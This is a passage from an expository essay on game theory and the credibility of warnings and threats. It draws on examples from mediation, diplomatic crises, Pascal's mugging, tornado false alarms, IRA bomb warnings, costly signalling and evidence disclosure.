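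The earlier example of A and B shows the problem. A demands 85 instead of the safe 65 and so runs a 40% risk of war. Now suppose there is also a mediator, who has private evidence about B's costs that is right nine times out of ten, whichever type B is.

A mediator who cares only about peace will tell A that B would fight over a demand for 85, even if the evidence suggests otherwise. If A believes this, it demands 65 and there is no war. If the mediator reports that B will give way, A demands 85, and there is a small chance that the evidence was wrong and war follows. Since the mediator gives the same advice whatever the evidence, A learns nothing from it and demands 85 anyway, so the risk of war remains 40%.

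A mediator who wants A to do well has no reason to mislead it. The mediator advises A to demand 65 when the evidence suggests that B has low costs, and 85 when it suggests high costs. A follows the advice, which raises its average payoff from 69 to 75. War happens only if B has low costs and the evidence wrongly suggests high ones, a probability of 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. In this example, the mediator prevents nine tenths of the wars even though it places no value on peace itself. A mediator who cares only about peace prevents none. A mediator on B's side would also fail, because B always wants A to believe that B will fight.

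Bias can make a mediator less useful when the task is to build trust between two parties. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd considered mediators who have no commitment to honesty and meet the parties only once. They are credible only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and do not find conflict too costly. Mediators who are biased toward one side, or who want only cooperation, are ineffective. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that a mediator can gain credibility without being biased. A democratic government, for example, may hesitate to deceive the parties because its own press is more likely to expose it.

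Kydd's argument applies to other warnings too. If an inspector is blamed for every accident but bears none of the cost of precautions, he will recommend precautions whatever he finds. The people who pay for them may reasonably ignore him, even though he gains nothing from the money they spend. His warnings would be more informative if he were also held responsible for unnecessary precautions.

### When asking for more puts a smaller concession at risk

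The size of a demand can reveal something about the claimant if asking for more risks getting less. Trager, in *The Scope of Demands*, starts from a crisis in 1859, when Austria and the Italian kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia both seemed ready for war. Other powers proposed that Austria pull back its troops while Piedmont demobilised, but Austria privately insisted that Piedmont demobilise first. The British ambassador concluded that there was no real hope that Austria would accept the compromise. Trager thinks the ambassador probably reasoned that Austria would not have passed up a fairly easy settlement unless it was willing to fight for more.

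A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose a claimant can demand either half or most of a disputed territory, and the responder then offers a small part, half or most of it. Fighting is worth 35 to every type of claimant, and getting most of the territory is worth 80. The types value the smaller settlements differently:

- A flexible claimant values a small part at 40 and half at 60, so it would accept anything rather than fight.
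- A firm claimant values a small part at 20 and half at 60, so it would fight unless it got at least half.
- A determined claimant values a small part at 10 and half at 30, so it would fight for anything less than most of the territory.

The responder also has private information. With probability 0.2 it would give up most of the territory to avoid a war, with probability 0.5 it would give up half at most, and with probability 0.3 it would give up only a small part. If it cannot bring itself to meet a demand, it offers a small part. A demand for half therefore succeeds 70% of the time and a demand for most of the territory succeeds 20% of the time. These are the claimant's average payoffs:

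| Type of claimant | Demands half | Demands most |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 54 | 48 |
| Firm | 52.5 | 44 |
| Determined | 35 | 44 |

Only a determined claimant does better by demanding most of the territory than by demanding half. The responder can therefore believe a claimant that makes the larger demand and threatens to fight for it, although making the demand does not itself reduce the claimant's payoff. If the claimant demands half, the responder learns only that the claimant is either flexible or firm.

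This equilibrium requires that the responder is unlikely to give in to the larger demand. If the chance that it would give up most of the territory rose above 0.35, while the chance that it would give up at least half stayed at 0.7, a flexible claimant would start to bluff. The responder must also think a claimant asking for half is fairly likely to fight for it, or it would offer less. Finally, there must be an intermediate settlement that the claimant could lose by making a threat. In Trager's model, if the claimant can only threaten or stay silent, and the responder can only give in or refuse, a threat does not carry this risk and conveys no information.

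Trager's result differs from Fearon's because the two models divide the gains from avoiding war differently. In Fearon's model, the side making the offer keeps those gains, so a low-cost B gets 35 whether or not A believes it. Trager assumes that the two sides share them, so a determined claimant benefits when the responder believes it. He considers this assumption more realistic, and notes how relieved American officials were in 1962 when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba without a fight.

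His other main example comes from the Gulf War. In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States demanded two days and seven days instead. Iraq could not have taken all its equipment on the shorter timetable, so it was unlikely to agree. By insisting on that timetable, the United States gave up a withdrawal it could probably have had, and Iraq could infer that the United States cared a great deal about weakening Iraq's army. But governments in a crisis receive many signals at once, and neither this case nor the Austrian one shows how much the size of the demand contributed to such an inference.

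The same reasoning may apply to warnings. Suppose a town engineer who could easily get money for repairs instead asks the council to close a bridge, knowing that the council will probably refuse and do nothing. An engineer who only wanted a larger budget would have asked for the repairs.

Private threats can also be informative because the responder can do more than concede or refuse. It may rearm or look for new allies, and a sender that did not mean the threat would suffer those consequences for nothing. In 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied privately that it could not promise to stay neutral. According to Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Russia took this seriously and from then on expected Germany to support Austria.

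But the same fear can keep a determined state silent. If it expects its opponent to use a warning to prepare for war, it may prefer to strike without one. Trager found that war can then occur even though the state could have given a believable warning that would have led its opponent to give way.

### Claims of enormous losses

The larger the possible loss, the less likely a warning has to be true to justify a concession. If conceding means losing 30 and ignoring a true warning means losing 30 million, a one-in-a-million chance that the warning is true is enough. Conceding on such a small chance is sensible when the responder knows independently how large the loss would be. But if the responder relies on the claimant's figure, the claimant can make conceding look justified by naming a larger loss.

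The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this to its limit in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to repay him many times over the next day. When Pascal objects that this is very unlikely, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers a reward so large that it outweighs Pascal's doubts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had described a version in 2007 in which the stranger instead threatens to harm a vast number of people. The argument has four premises:

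1. Pascal should accept any exchange whose benefit, multiplied by its probability, exceeds its cost.
2. There is no limit to how valuable a reward can be, and twice as much of it is twice as good.
3. Pascal cannot be completely certain that the mugger is lying, so he must give the promise some probability above zero.
4. The mugger can increase the promised reward faster than Pascal's credence, meaning the probability he gives to the promise, falls in response.

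If all four are true, some promised reward is large enough that Pascal should hand over his wallet. Suppose the wallet is worth 10 and he gives the mugger's story a probability of one in a trillion. Then any reward worth more than 10 trillion is enough, provided that naming it does not make the story less believable.

One reply is to reject the fourth premise and hold that credence should fall as the claimed stake rises. This works only if credence falls at least roughly in inverse proportion to the stake. Suppose a responder gives a claimed loss of *L* a probability of 10/*L*. The loss multiplied by its probability is then always 10, so no claim justifies conceding something worth 30. If the probability is instead 1/√*L*, the product is √*L*, and any claim above 900 justifies the concession.

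In response to Yudkowsky's version, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability of such a claim should fall in proportion to the number of people at stake. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so anyone who is told they are in that position should think it correspondingly unlikely. But a responder who reasons this way would need extraordinarily strong evidence before acting on a true claim of this kind.

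A more ordinary reason to doubt a warning is that the claimant may be exaggerating to win a concession. Suppose half of claimants are honest, and one severe danger in 200 would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. Honest claimants report the true loss, while opportunists always claim 1,000. Only about 0.1% of claims of 1,000 then come from honest claimants. The responder's average loss after such a claim is about 22, so it refuses to pay 30. But it would concede to a claim of 100, because only honest claimants make one.

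Opportunists would then do better to claim 100 themselves. If they all did, the average loss behind a claim of 100 would be about 34, and the responder would still concede. Disbelieving the largest claims therefore protects a responder from the crudest exaggeration, but not from opportunists who make their claims sound ordinary.

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, found a related pattern in a more general model where the sender may be honest and the receiver may be naive. Senders exaggerate, and receivers become sceptical. A receiver who is not naive may even respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action.

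Other replies to Bostrom's puzzle reject its first or second premise, arguing either that people should disregard sufficiently small probabilities or that value has an upper limit. A limit is often realistic for a responder with finite wealth. If it cannot lose more than 10,000, it should never make a concession costing 30 when it gives the claim a probability below 0.003, however large a figure the claimant names. But the limit does not help much against moderate inflation, such as doubling the true loss, because the doubled figure does not look absurd.

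### Costless threats in the laboratory

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested whether costless threats affect behaviour when the two sides' interests conflict. In their game, a defender faced eight potential entrants one after another. Each entrant chose whether to challenge or stay out, and the defender chose whether to fight any challenge. The defender is the claimant because it makes the threat, and an entrant concedes by staying out.

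One third of defenders were strong and preferred to fight. The rest were weak, earning 160 from backing down and 70 from fighting. Entrants knew these proportions but not which type they faced. They could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges, so a weak defender had a reason to fight early to build a reputation.

The subjects first played five repetitions without messages. Then each defender had to tell each entrant, through the computer, whether it would fight. Only that entrant saw the message, so a defender who broke its word suffered no penalty with later entrants. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight, and the threats should change nothing.

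Defenders sent threats 91% of the time, but entrants still took them into account. The table shows the share of entrants who challenged the defender.

| Situation | No threat | After a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 83% | 38% |
| Second round, defender challenged in the first and did not back down | 26% | 12% |
| Second round, defender not challenged in the first | 100% | 52% |
| Defender had already backed down | 95% | 85% |

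The first-round drop of 45 percentage points is statistically significant, and so is the second-round difference for defenders nobody had yet challenged. The other two differences could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same few people. After the second round, when entrants could judge a defender by its actions, threats no longer deterred entrants facing a defender that had not backed down.

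Making a threat also seems to have changed how the defenders behaved. Weak defenders fought 16 percentage points more often in the first round when they could send messages, although this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Entrants could not have learned much from the threats about which defenders were strong. With a threat rate of 91%, a threat would raise the probability that a defender was strong only from 0.33 to about 0.37, even if every strong defender made one. Tingley and Walter suggest that skilled players may have used threats to show that they understood the game. In theory, even weak defenders should fight in the early rounds to protect their reputations, so entrants should stay out. Without messages, 83% entered, far more than predicted, and threats brought play closer to the prediction. Threats may also have worked because some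 defenders disliked lying or wanted to act consistently with what they had said.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, had already shown that lies with no direct effect on payoffs can succeed when some players are not fully rational. He started from D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. In some versions of his model, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

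The experiment has some weaknesses. The first-round comparison rests on 1,251 choices by only 16 entrants. Every subject played without messages first, so some of the change may reflect practice. Tingley and Walter think practice is unlikely to explain such a large effect, because behaviour changed little as subjects repeated the game without messages. They still recommend reversing the order in future work. Students may also respond to threats differently from experienced officials.

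Earlier experiments in which players had conflicting interests found that messages had weaker effects. Tingley and Walter report that in the strike games run by Forsythe and colleagues, people behaved much the same whether or not they could send costless messages. In an experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan, people who lied while bargaining did better in the short run, but their partners punished them later. Unchecked messages seem to have had the most influence on listeners who knew almost nothing about the speaker.

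## What makes a warning credible when no proof is offered?

Entrants in Tingley and Walter's experiment stopped paying attention to threats once they could judge a defender by its past actions. A claimant without proof can therefore try to build a record of telling the truth. It can also back its claim with an act that would not be worth taking if the claim were false.

### How a dishonest claimant earns trust

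Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A person with bad motives can do this too, and may eventually gain more by using that reputation to deceive than by keeping it.

Suppose the claimant and responder from the running example meet twice. As before, the danger is severe with probability 0.2, and a concession is worth 30 to the claimant. Half of claimants are honest and the rest are opportunists. At the second meeting every amount is three times as large. After each meeting, the responder finds out whether the danger was severe.

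Opportunists behave honestly at the first meeting because a false warning would ruin their chances at the second. An opportunist who warns when the first danger is mild gains 30, but the responder then knows it is an opportunist and refuses it at the second meeting. If it stays silent instead, it can warn at the second meeting whatever the danger and gain 90. The responder therefore loses 6 on average at the first meeting, compared with 18 if the two sides met once. At the second meeting, opportunists always warn, and two warnings in three are false.

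The responder learns nothing about the claimant from this clean record, because both kinds of claimant would have produced it. A clean record is more informative if some opportunists have already warned falsely and been exposed. Suppose only 30% of claimants are honest, too few for the responder to heed a warning in a single meeting. In equilibrium, 40% of opportunists who see a mild danger at the first meeting warn falsely and expose themselves. About 42% of the claimants who stay silent are then honest, just enough for the responder to concede some of the time at the second meeting. It concedes to one warning in three, so an opportunist does equally well by taking 30 at the first meeting or waiting for a one-in-three chance of 90.

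In this example, a true warning at the first meeting would not have improved the claimant's reputation, because an opportunist facing a severe danger would have given the same warning. Claimants earn trust only by staying silent when a false warning would have benefited them.

Sobel's theory also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts. If the two sides expect ten meetings with equal stakes, and half of claimants are honest, an opportunist who sees a mild danger at the first meeting can gain 30 by lying, but gains nothing afterwards. If it stays honest until the last meeting, it can expect 6 from true warnings at each of the next eight meetings and 30 from a final warning, for a total of 78.

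This restraint depends on some doubt about the claimant's type. If the responder were certain that the claimant was an opportunist, it would ignore the warning at their last meeting. The claimant would then have no reputation to protect at the meeting before, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, started from a game by the economist Reinhard Selten in which this kind of reasoning eliminates reputations, and showed that a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs can restore them.

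Credibility also depends on whether the responder eventually learns the truth. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) studied listeners who are unsure about both the facts and the sender's motives. A bad sender can choose messages that a good sender would plausibly have sent if the facts were different. For example, someone who constantly reports severe dangers could be an honest observer of a dangerous world or a liar in a safe one. They found that listeners can still disagree about the facts after an unlimited number of messages.

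Some animals also seem to respond to warnings based on who gives them. In the playback experiments in *Who do you trust?*, breeding Siberian jays immediately fled a feeder when they heard a former group member's warning call. They did not do so for neighbours, which they met every day but which gave deceptive calls more often.

### An adversary who can wait

An intelligent adversary can damage the reputation of someone who warns about it by doing nothing. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who receives noisy private information in each period about whether an adversary could attack. The expert wants the decision maker to take precautions, but also to believe later warnings. An adversary that could attack may wait, which makes the expert's warning look like a false alarm.

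These delays make the decision maker tired of warnings, but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because it wants to avoid too many false alarms. Kolb and Conitzer found that, overall, the delays can bring the expert's incentives closer to the decision maker's, which benefits both.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the expert's evidence is either weak, meaning a 10% chance that the adversary can attack, or strong, meaning a 60% chance. The expert gains 100 from a warning if an attack follows and loses 10 in credibility if none does. The table shows the expert's average gain from warning instead of staying silent.

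| Adversary's behaviour | Expert has weak evidence | Expert has strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks whenever it can | 1 | 56 |
| Postpones half of the attacks it could make | −4.5 | 23 |

If the adversary attacks whenever it can, the expert warns on any evidence, so the decision maker learns nothing from a warning. If the adversary postpones half of its attacks, the expert warns only when the evidence is strong, and after a warning there is a 60% chance that the adversary can attack.

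Warnings stay informative in this example as long as the expert loses enough from a false alarm to keep quiet about weak evidence, but not so much that it also keeps quiet about strong evidence. That loss must be between about 11 and 150 if the adversary never waits, and between about 5 and 43 if the adversary postpones half of its attacks. Postponing attacks can therefore stop an expert from warning too readily, but it can also stop a careful expert from warning at all. For example, an expert who loses 60 from each false alarm would report strong evidence if the adversary never waited, but would say nothing if the adversary postponed half of its attacks.

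Kolb and Conitzer also found that the expert's ability to exaggerate sometimes helps both the expert and the decision maker. Exaggeration can lead to more defensive action, which gives the adversary more reason to wait.

Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, studied a similar problem in which a terrorist may postpone an attack because the public is alert. The public may then wrongly conclude that the warning was a false alarm and respond less to the next one. In their model, this can lead a government either to keep a warning in place for long periods or to tolerate more attacks at lower warning levels. They recommended that governments decide on public warnings separately from security deployments, so that they can increase security without making the public less responsive to later warnings.

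### Was the warning false, or did it work?

A warning is hard to judge after people have acted on it, because their precautions may have prevented the harm. In the running example, a concession removes the danger completely, so a responder who concedes will see no harm whether the danger was severe or mild, and its belief about the claimant should stay the same. This weakens the restraint in the two-meeting example, since an opportunist has no reason to fear exposure if the concession removes the evidence. It also hurts honest claimants, who get no credit for true warnings.

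Precautions that usually work also make it hard to learn whether a warning was true. Suppose a government thinks a warning of a terrorist attack has an even chance of being true, that a true warning would certainly be followed by an attack if ignored, and that extra security would stop nine attacks in ten. If the government increases security and nothing happens, the probability that the warning was true falls only from 0.5 to about 0.47. If it had ignored the warning and nothing had happened, it would have known the warning was false.

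After a holiday weekend passed without a terrorist attack, some commentators accused the government of crying wolf. Maxwell, a retired U.S. Army Special Forces colonel, objected that they did so "simply because nothing happened", and argued that the warnings had contributed to security measures that may have prevented an attack. He was right that the quiet weekend did not discredit the warnings, but it was hardly evidence for them either.

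A responder can sometimes check a warning even after acting on it. If an engineer's warning leads a town to close a bridge, inspectors can still examine the beam for cracks. If some towns act on a warning and similar ones do not, comparing them may show what the precautions prevented. Warnings are easiest to judge when precautions do not affect whether the danger occurs. Sheltering in a basement does not stop a tornado, so forecasters can count their false alarms.

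### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three in four U.S. tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect was about as large as that of giving people more time to prepare.

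In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done, which casualty figures do not show directly. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This does not fit well with the theory that people keep track of a forecaster's mistakes and lose trust in it. People may respond to experience without being able to report it accurately, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some counted a warning as false if the tornado changed direction, while the National Weather Service does so if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period.

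Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect on behaviour in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people took protective action. People were more likely to take shelter or other precautions if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought the alerts were more accurate.

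These results seriously challenge the idea that false alarms always breed complacency, but the surveys may have missed a modest effect. The average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm. With so many counties near the maximum, the surveys had few places with reliable warnings for comparison. Trainor and colleagues point out that earlier research on hurricanes and floods also mostly found no false-alarm effect. The evidence on tornadoes is mixed and doesn't justify assuming that every false warning reduces trust in the next one by a predictable amount.

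People can also stop responding to warnings for reasons other than distrust. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly to safety after the early alerts, but their response weakened considerably as the war continued.

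The researchers tested several explanations for the decline. Changes in the devices' altitude did not suggest that people had switched to nearby underground shelters. The response also declined among people who were travelling or away from home, so people sheltering in their own hallways could not fully explain the decline. The decline was similar in areas with relatively few and many recent false alarms, so reliable alerts did not prevent it. It was steeper where people had spent more time under alert, which suggests that they were worn out by the alerts or had grown used to the danger.

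Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the response to alerts prevented civilian casualties equal to 35% to 45% of those observed. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they could have avoided another 8% to 15% of the observed casualties. These estimates depend on assumptions about how movement affects casualties, but the decline in movement is clear from the data. The response was about 50% larger on days when the government also issued special nationwide alerts based on highly credible intelligence. A claimant with an honest record may therefore still need to distinguish its most important warnings from routine ones.

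### Why police believed the IRA

On 15 June 1996, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) parked a truck containing a 3,300-pound bomb in the centre of Manchester, where at least 75,000 people were shopping. Its members then phoned emergency lines and media organisations to say where the truck was and roughly when the bomb would explode. The police had about ninety minutes to clear the area, and nobody was killed.

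Brown (2015), in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, asked why governments believe bomb warnings from their enemies. He interviewed former IRA members and police in Northern Ireland and Spain, where the Basque separatist group ETA also gave warnings. He concluded that governments respond when militants are known to warn only of real attacks, and when few pranksters make similar calls. The groups wanted to be believed because killing civilians could reduce their local support, and because evacuations were expensive for the government. An evacuation did not stop a bomb from going off, so the police could soon tell whether a warning was true.

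Brown found that militants limited their own hoaxes so that governments would keep responding. Suppose the police, like the responder in the running example, act on calls only if more than 30% are true. If a group makes 10 true calls a year, the police will tolerate up to 23 false ones. If pranksters already make 20 false calls, the group can make only three of its own. A large number of pranks can therefore force militants to be more truthful. Brown's model predicts this, and his interviews led him to the same conclusion.

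With 30 prank calls a year, only a quarter of calls would be true even if the group never lied, and the police would ignore them all. The group then needs a way to distinguish its calls from the pranks. Militants and governments sometimes worked together to do this, using codes, repeated messages and trusted intermediaries such as journalists. A code proves who is calling, but the police still have to rely on the group's record to judge whether there is a bomb.

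### When the cost of an act makes a claim believable

A claimant with no record can still persuade the responder by sending a costly signal. This is an act that is worth taking to win the concession if the claim is true, but not if it is false.

Suppose the claimant in the running example makes a product that may be dangerous, and the concession is public help worth 30 to it. The claimant can withhold the product from sale before asking for help. Withholding costs it 40 in lost profits if the danger is mild, but only 10 if the danger is severe, because accidents and lawsuits would then have wiped out most of the profits anyway.

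| | Danger severe | Danger mild |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of withholding the product | 10 | 40 |
| Value of the concession | 30 | 30 |
| Net gain from withholding and winning the concession | 20 | −10 |

The claimant withholds the product only if the danger is severe. When the responder sees the product withheld, it can be certain that the danger is severe and concede. The responder loses 6 on average, the same as if it could observe the danger directly.

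Withholding a product is a credible signal only if it costs an honest claimant less than the 30 it could win and costs an opportunist more. If withholding a severely dangerous product cost 35 instead of 10, even an honest claimant would not do it. If withholding a mildly dangerous product cost only 25, opportunists would do it too. The responder therefore cannot judge the claim well from the size of the cost alone. It also needs to know how much more withholding would cost a claimant whose claim was false.

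The signal can also fail if the act brings the claimant another benefit. Suppose withholding the product attracts publicity worth 15, because customers and investors take it as a sign of power or responsibility. A claimant whose danger is mild would now gain 30 + 15 − 40 = 5 by withholding the product and winning the concession. An AI developer that delays a release because of its own test results might benefit from this kind of publicity.

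Every claimant would now withhold its product if the responder always conceded. Only claimants facing a severe danger would withhold if the responder never conceded, because the publicity alone is worth more to them than the 10 they lose by withholding. In equilibrium, about 58% of claimants with a mild danger withhold the product, and the responder concedes to five in six of all claimants who withhold. The responder loses 20 on average, just as it would if it never conceded. The publicity therefore makes the signal worthless to the responder, although claimants still withhold their products to send it.

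This problem would not have arisen if the publicity benefit had been below 10. The responder could also restore the signal by offering a concession worth less than 25 to the claimant, if that would still remove the danger. An observer who counts only the lost sales would wrongly treat the withheld product as proof.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it later backs down. The government bears the sunk costs whatever happens, but it avoids the penalty if the threat works or if it carries the threat out.

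Suppose a state threatens war to win a concession worth 50. Its opponent will give way half the time if it believes the threat and resist otherwise. If the opponent resists, the state can fight or back down. War is worth 10 to a determined state, −15 to a wavering one and −60 to an unwilling one, while backing down is worth 0 before any penalty. The table compares a sunk cost of 26 with a public pledge that brings a penalty of 55 for backing down.

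| Type of state | Average payoff from sinking 26 | Average payoff from the pledge | If the opponent resists after a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 4 | 30 | Fights |
| Wavering | −1 | 17.5 | Fights |
| Unwilling | −1 | −2.5 | Backs down |

Each state would get 0 by making no threat. Only a determined state is willing to sink the cost, while both determined and wavering states are willing to make the pledge. The opponent can believe either signal, because every state that sends one would fight if necessary. But a wavering state that makes the pledge may end up in a war it would otherwise have avoided.

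Fearon's more general model gave similar results. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the option to tie their hands creates a greater risk of war before anyone has made a threat. In equilibrium, they never bluff with either kind of signal.

Military preparations impose a sunk cost, but they can also improve a state's chances of winning. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that powerful states can therefore use them to win better settlements while lowering the risk of war. This differs from Banks's finding that stronger types must run a greater risk of war to get better settlements. Slantchev cautions that token deployments are unlikely to work, since the forces must be large enough to matter in a fight. Preparations on that scale are expensive, and a government may prefer fighting to paying for them merely to threaten.

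A party can make its warning more credible by agreeing to a penalty if its claim proves false. In the running example, suppose the claimant promises to pay 40 if an investigation later finds that the danger was mild. An honest claimant pays nothing, provided the investigation makes no mistakes. The promise deters an opportunist who hopes to gain 30 only if the investigation has more than a 75% chance of exposing a false claim. Legal penalties for false statements also depend on detection, so they will deter few opportunists if the concession removes the evidence.

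### Do voters punish empty threats?

A leader who publicly threatens war and then does nothing may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. A foreign government that knows about it has more reason to believe the threat.

Michael Tomz tested the first part of this argument in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), with survey experiments on the American public. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out of the conflict. In another, he threatened to use American forces and then failed to send them. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the main difference was the broken threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the empty threat.

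Tomz found that the penalty for backing down grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens. He also found some evidence that people disapproved because they cared about the reputation of the country or its leader. But respondents reacted to a short, unambiguous story about a hypothetical president. A real leader can word a threat vaguely, say that circumstances have changed, or argue that staying out was the better policy.

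In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats that clearly committed them, because they thought such threats were unwise. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier words. People also cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. Audience costs did play a secondary role in a few cases where the public already favoured a tough policy.

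The shortage of punished leaders does not by itself refute the theory, because leaders who expect voters to punish empty threats will make few of them, and historians will rarely see the punishment. But Snyder and Borghard also found that authoritarian governments did not understand democratic threats as the theory requires. This objection is harder to answer, because an audience cost cannot make a threat more believable to an opponent who doesn't know about it. Tomz's experiment is good evidence that voters can dislike broken threats, but it did not test whether foreign governments take this into account.

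### Why a strong party may choose to look weak

If a costly signal would win a concession, a responder may conclude that a claimant who sends none has nothing to report. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) uses China's entry into the Korean War to show how that conclusion can be wrong.

In autumn 1950, the United States was deciding whether to send its forces into North Korea. China objected, but through propaganda and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. American officials saw none of the preparations they expected from a country ready to fight the United States. In late November, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, facing more than 440,000 on the United Nations side. China had in fact secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country, marching them at night and ordering them to stand still if an aircraft appeared.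 Their counter-attack defeated the United Nations offensive.

China might have deterred the advance by showing its army openly. But this would have exposed its troops to American air attack and given the United States time to strengthen its own forces. A state in this position wants its opponent to think it is strong during bargaining but weak if they go to war.

A numerical version of Slantchev's model shows how a state can resolve this conflict. Suppose a state is disputing a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. The state is strong with probability one third and otherwise weak. If war breaks out, the opponent can mobilise extra forces at a further cost of 10. A strong state would win with probability 0.8 if the opponent had not mobilised and 0.5 if it had. For a weak state, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.25. Mobilising is therefore worthwhile for the opponent only if the state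 is fairly likely to be strong.

In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands 50. A strong state demands 70 half the time, which reveals its strength, and otherwise demands 50 like a weak one. The opponent responds as follows:

| Demand | How often the opponent refuses | Does it mobilise before fighting? | Strong state's average payoff | Weak state's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60% | Yes | 52 | 37 |
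| 50 | 10% | No | 52 | 47 |

A strong state does equally well with either demand. If it demands 50 and the opponent agrees, it gets a worse settlement, but if the opponent refuses, the state fights an unprepared enemy and expects 70 from the war instead of 40. After a demand for 50, the opponent still has to allow for a 20% chance that the state is strong.

Slantchev's explanation of China's behaviour is one of several. Some historians argue that China's threats were credible and that American officials mistakenly dismissed them. Others think China wanted to fight. Slantchev's model still shows that the American inference could have been wrong even if both governments were rational. It also suggests that democracies may be at a serious disadvantage in a crisis because they find it harder to hide their willingness to fight.

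## If the claimant has proof, when will it show it?

A claimant with proof could show it instead of relying on its record or on costly acts, as a claimant without proof must. Economists call evidence "hard" if its holder can withhold it but cannot forge it. A complete test log kept by an independent laboratory comes close to this standard.

In the running example, hard evidence solves the responder's problem. A claimant facing a severe danger shows its proof and wins the concession, while one facing a mild danger has no proof to show. The responder concedes only to proof and loses just 6 on average.

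Dangers are rarely just severe or mild, however. A claimant with only moderately alarming evidence might prefer to withhold it and let the responder guess. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that under certain conditions this would not work.

### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. If he says that there are at least six, they should conclude that there are exactly six.

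The same reasoning applies to a danger. Suppose its severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the responder concedes an amount equal to its estimate of that severity. The claimant wants the largest possible concession and has evidence that would reveal the exact severity.

If only claimants with a severity above 80 show their evidence, the silent ones average 40, so the responder concedes 40 to them. Every claimant between 40 and 80 would then do better to show its evidence. Once they do, the silent claimants average 20, and those between 20 and 40 have a reason to show theirs. This process, called unravelling, lowers the average to 10, then to 5, and so on until only a claimant with a severity of zero has nothing to gain by showing its evidence.

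*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a shorter argument. A claimant can always show exactly what it has, so in equilibrium the responder never underestimates its severity. The responder's estimates must also be right on average, so it could overestimate some claimants only if it underestimated others. It therefore estimates every claimant's severity correctly.

Milgrom also had to exclude babbling equilibria, which he did by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every report. A buyer who sees precise proof of quality has no good reason to ignore it.

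Unravelling does not need competition or a continuing relationship. Grossman deliberately considered a single seller who would never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the most to gain by misleading him. But the argument does need all of the following to be true:

- The responder knows that the claimant has evidence.
- The claimant can show the evidence at no cost.
- The claimant cannot forge it.
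- Everyone knows whether the claimant wants the danger to seem severe or harmless.
- The responder assumes that a silent claimant has the least helpful evidence possible.

### The claimant may have no evidence

A claimant that has run no tests will also be silent, and usually cannot prove that it has nothing to show. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains why complete scepticism is then a mistake. Some silent sellers have no information, so sellers with bad news can hide among them.

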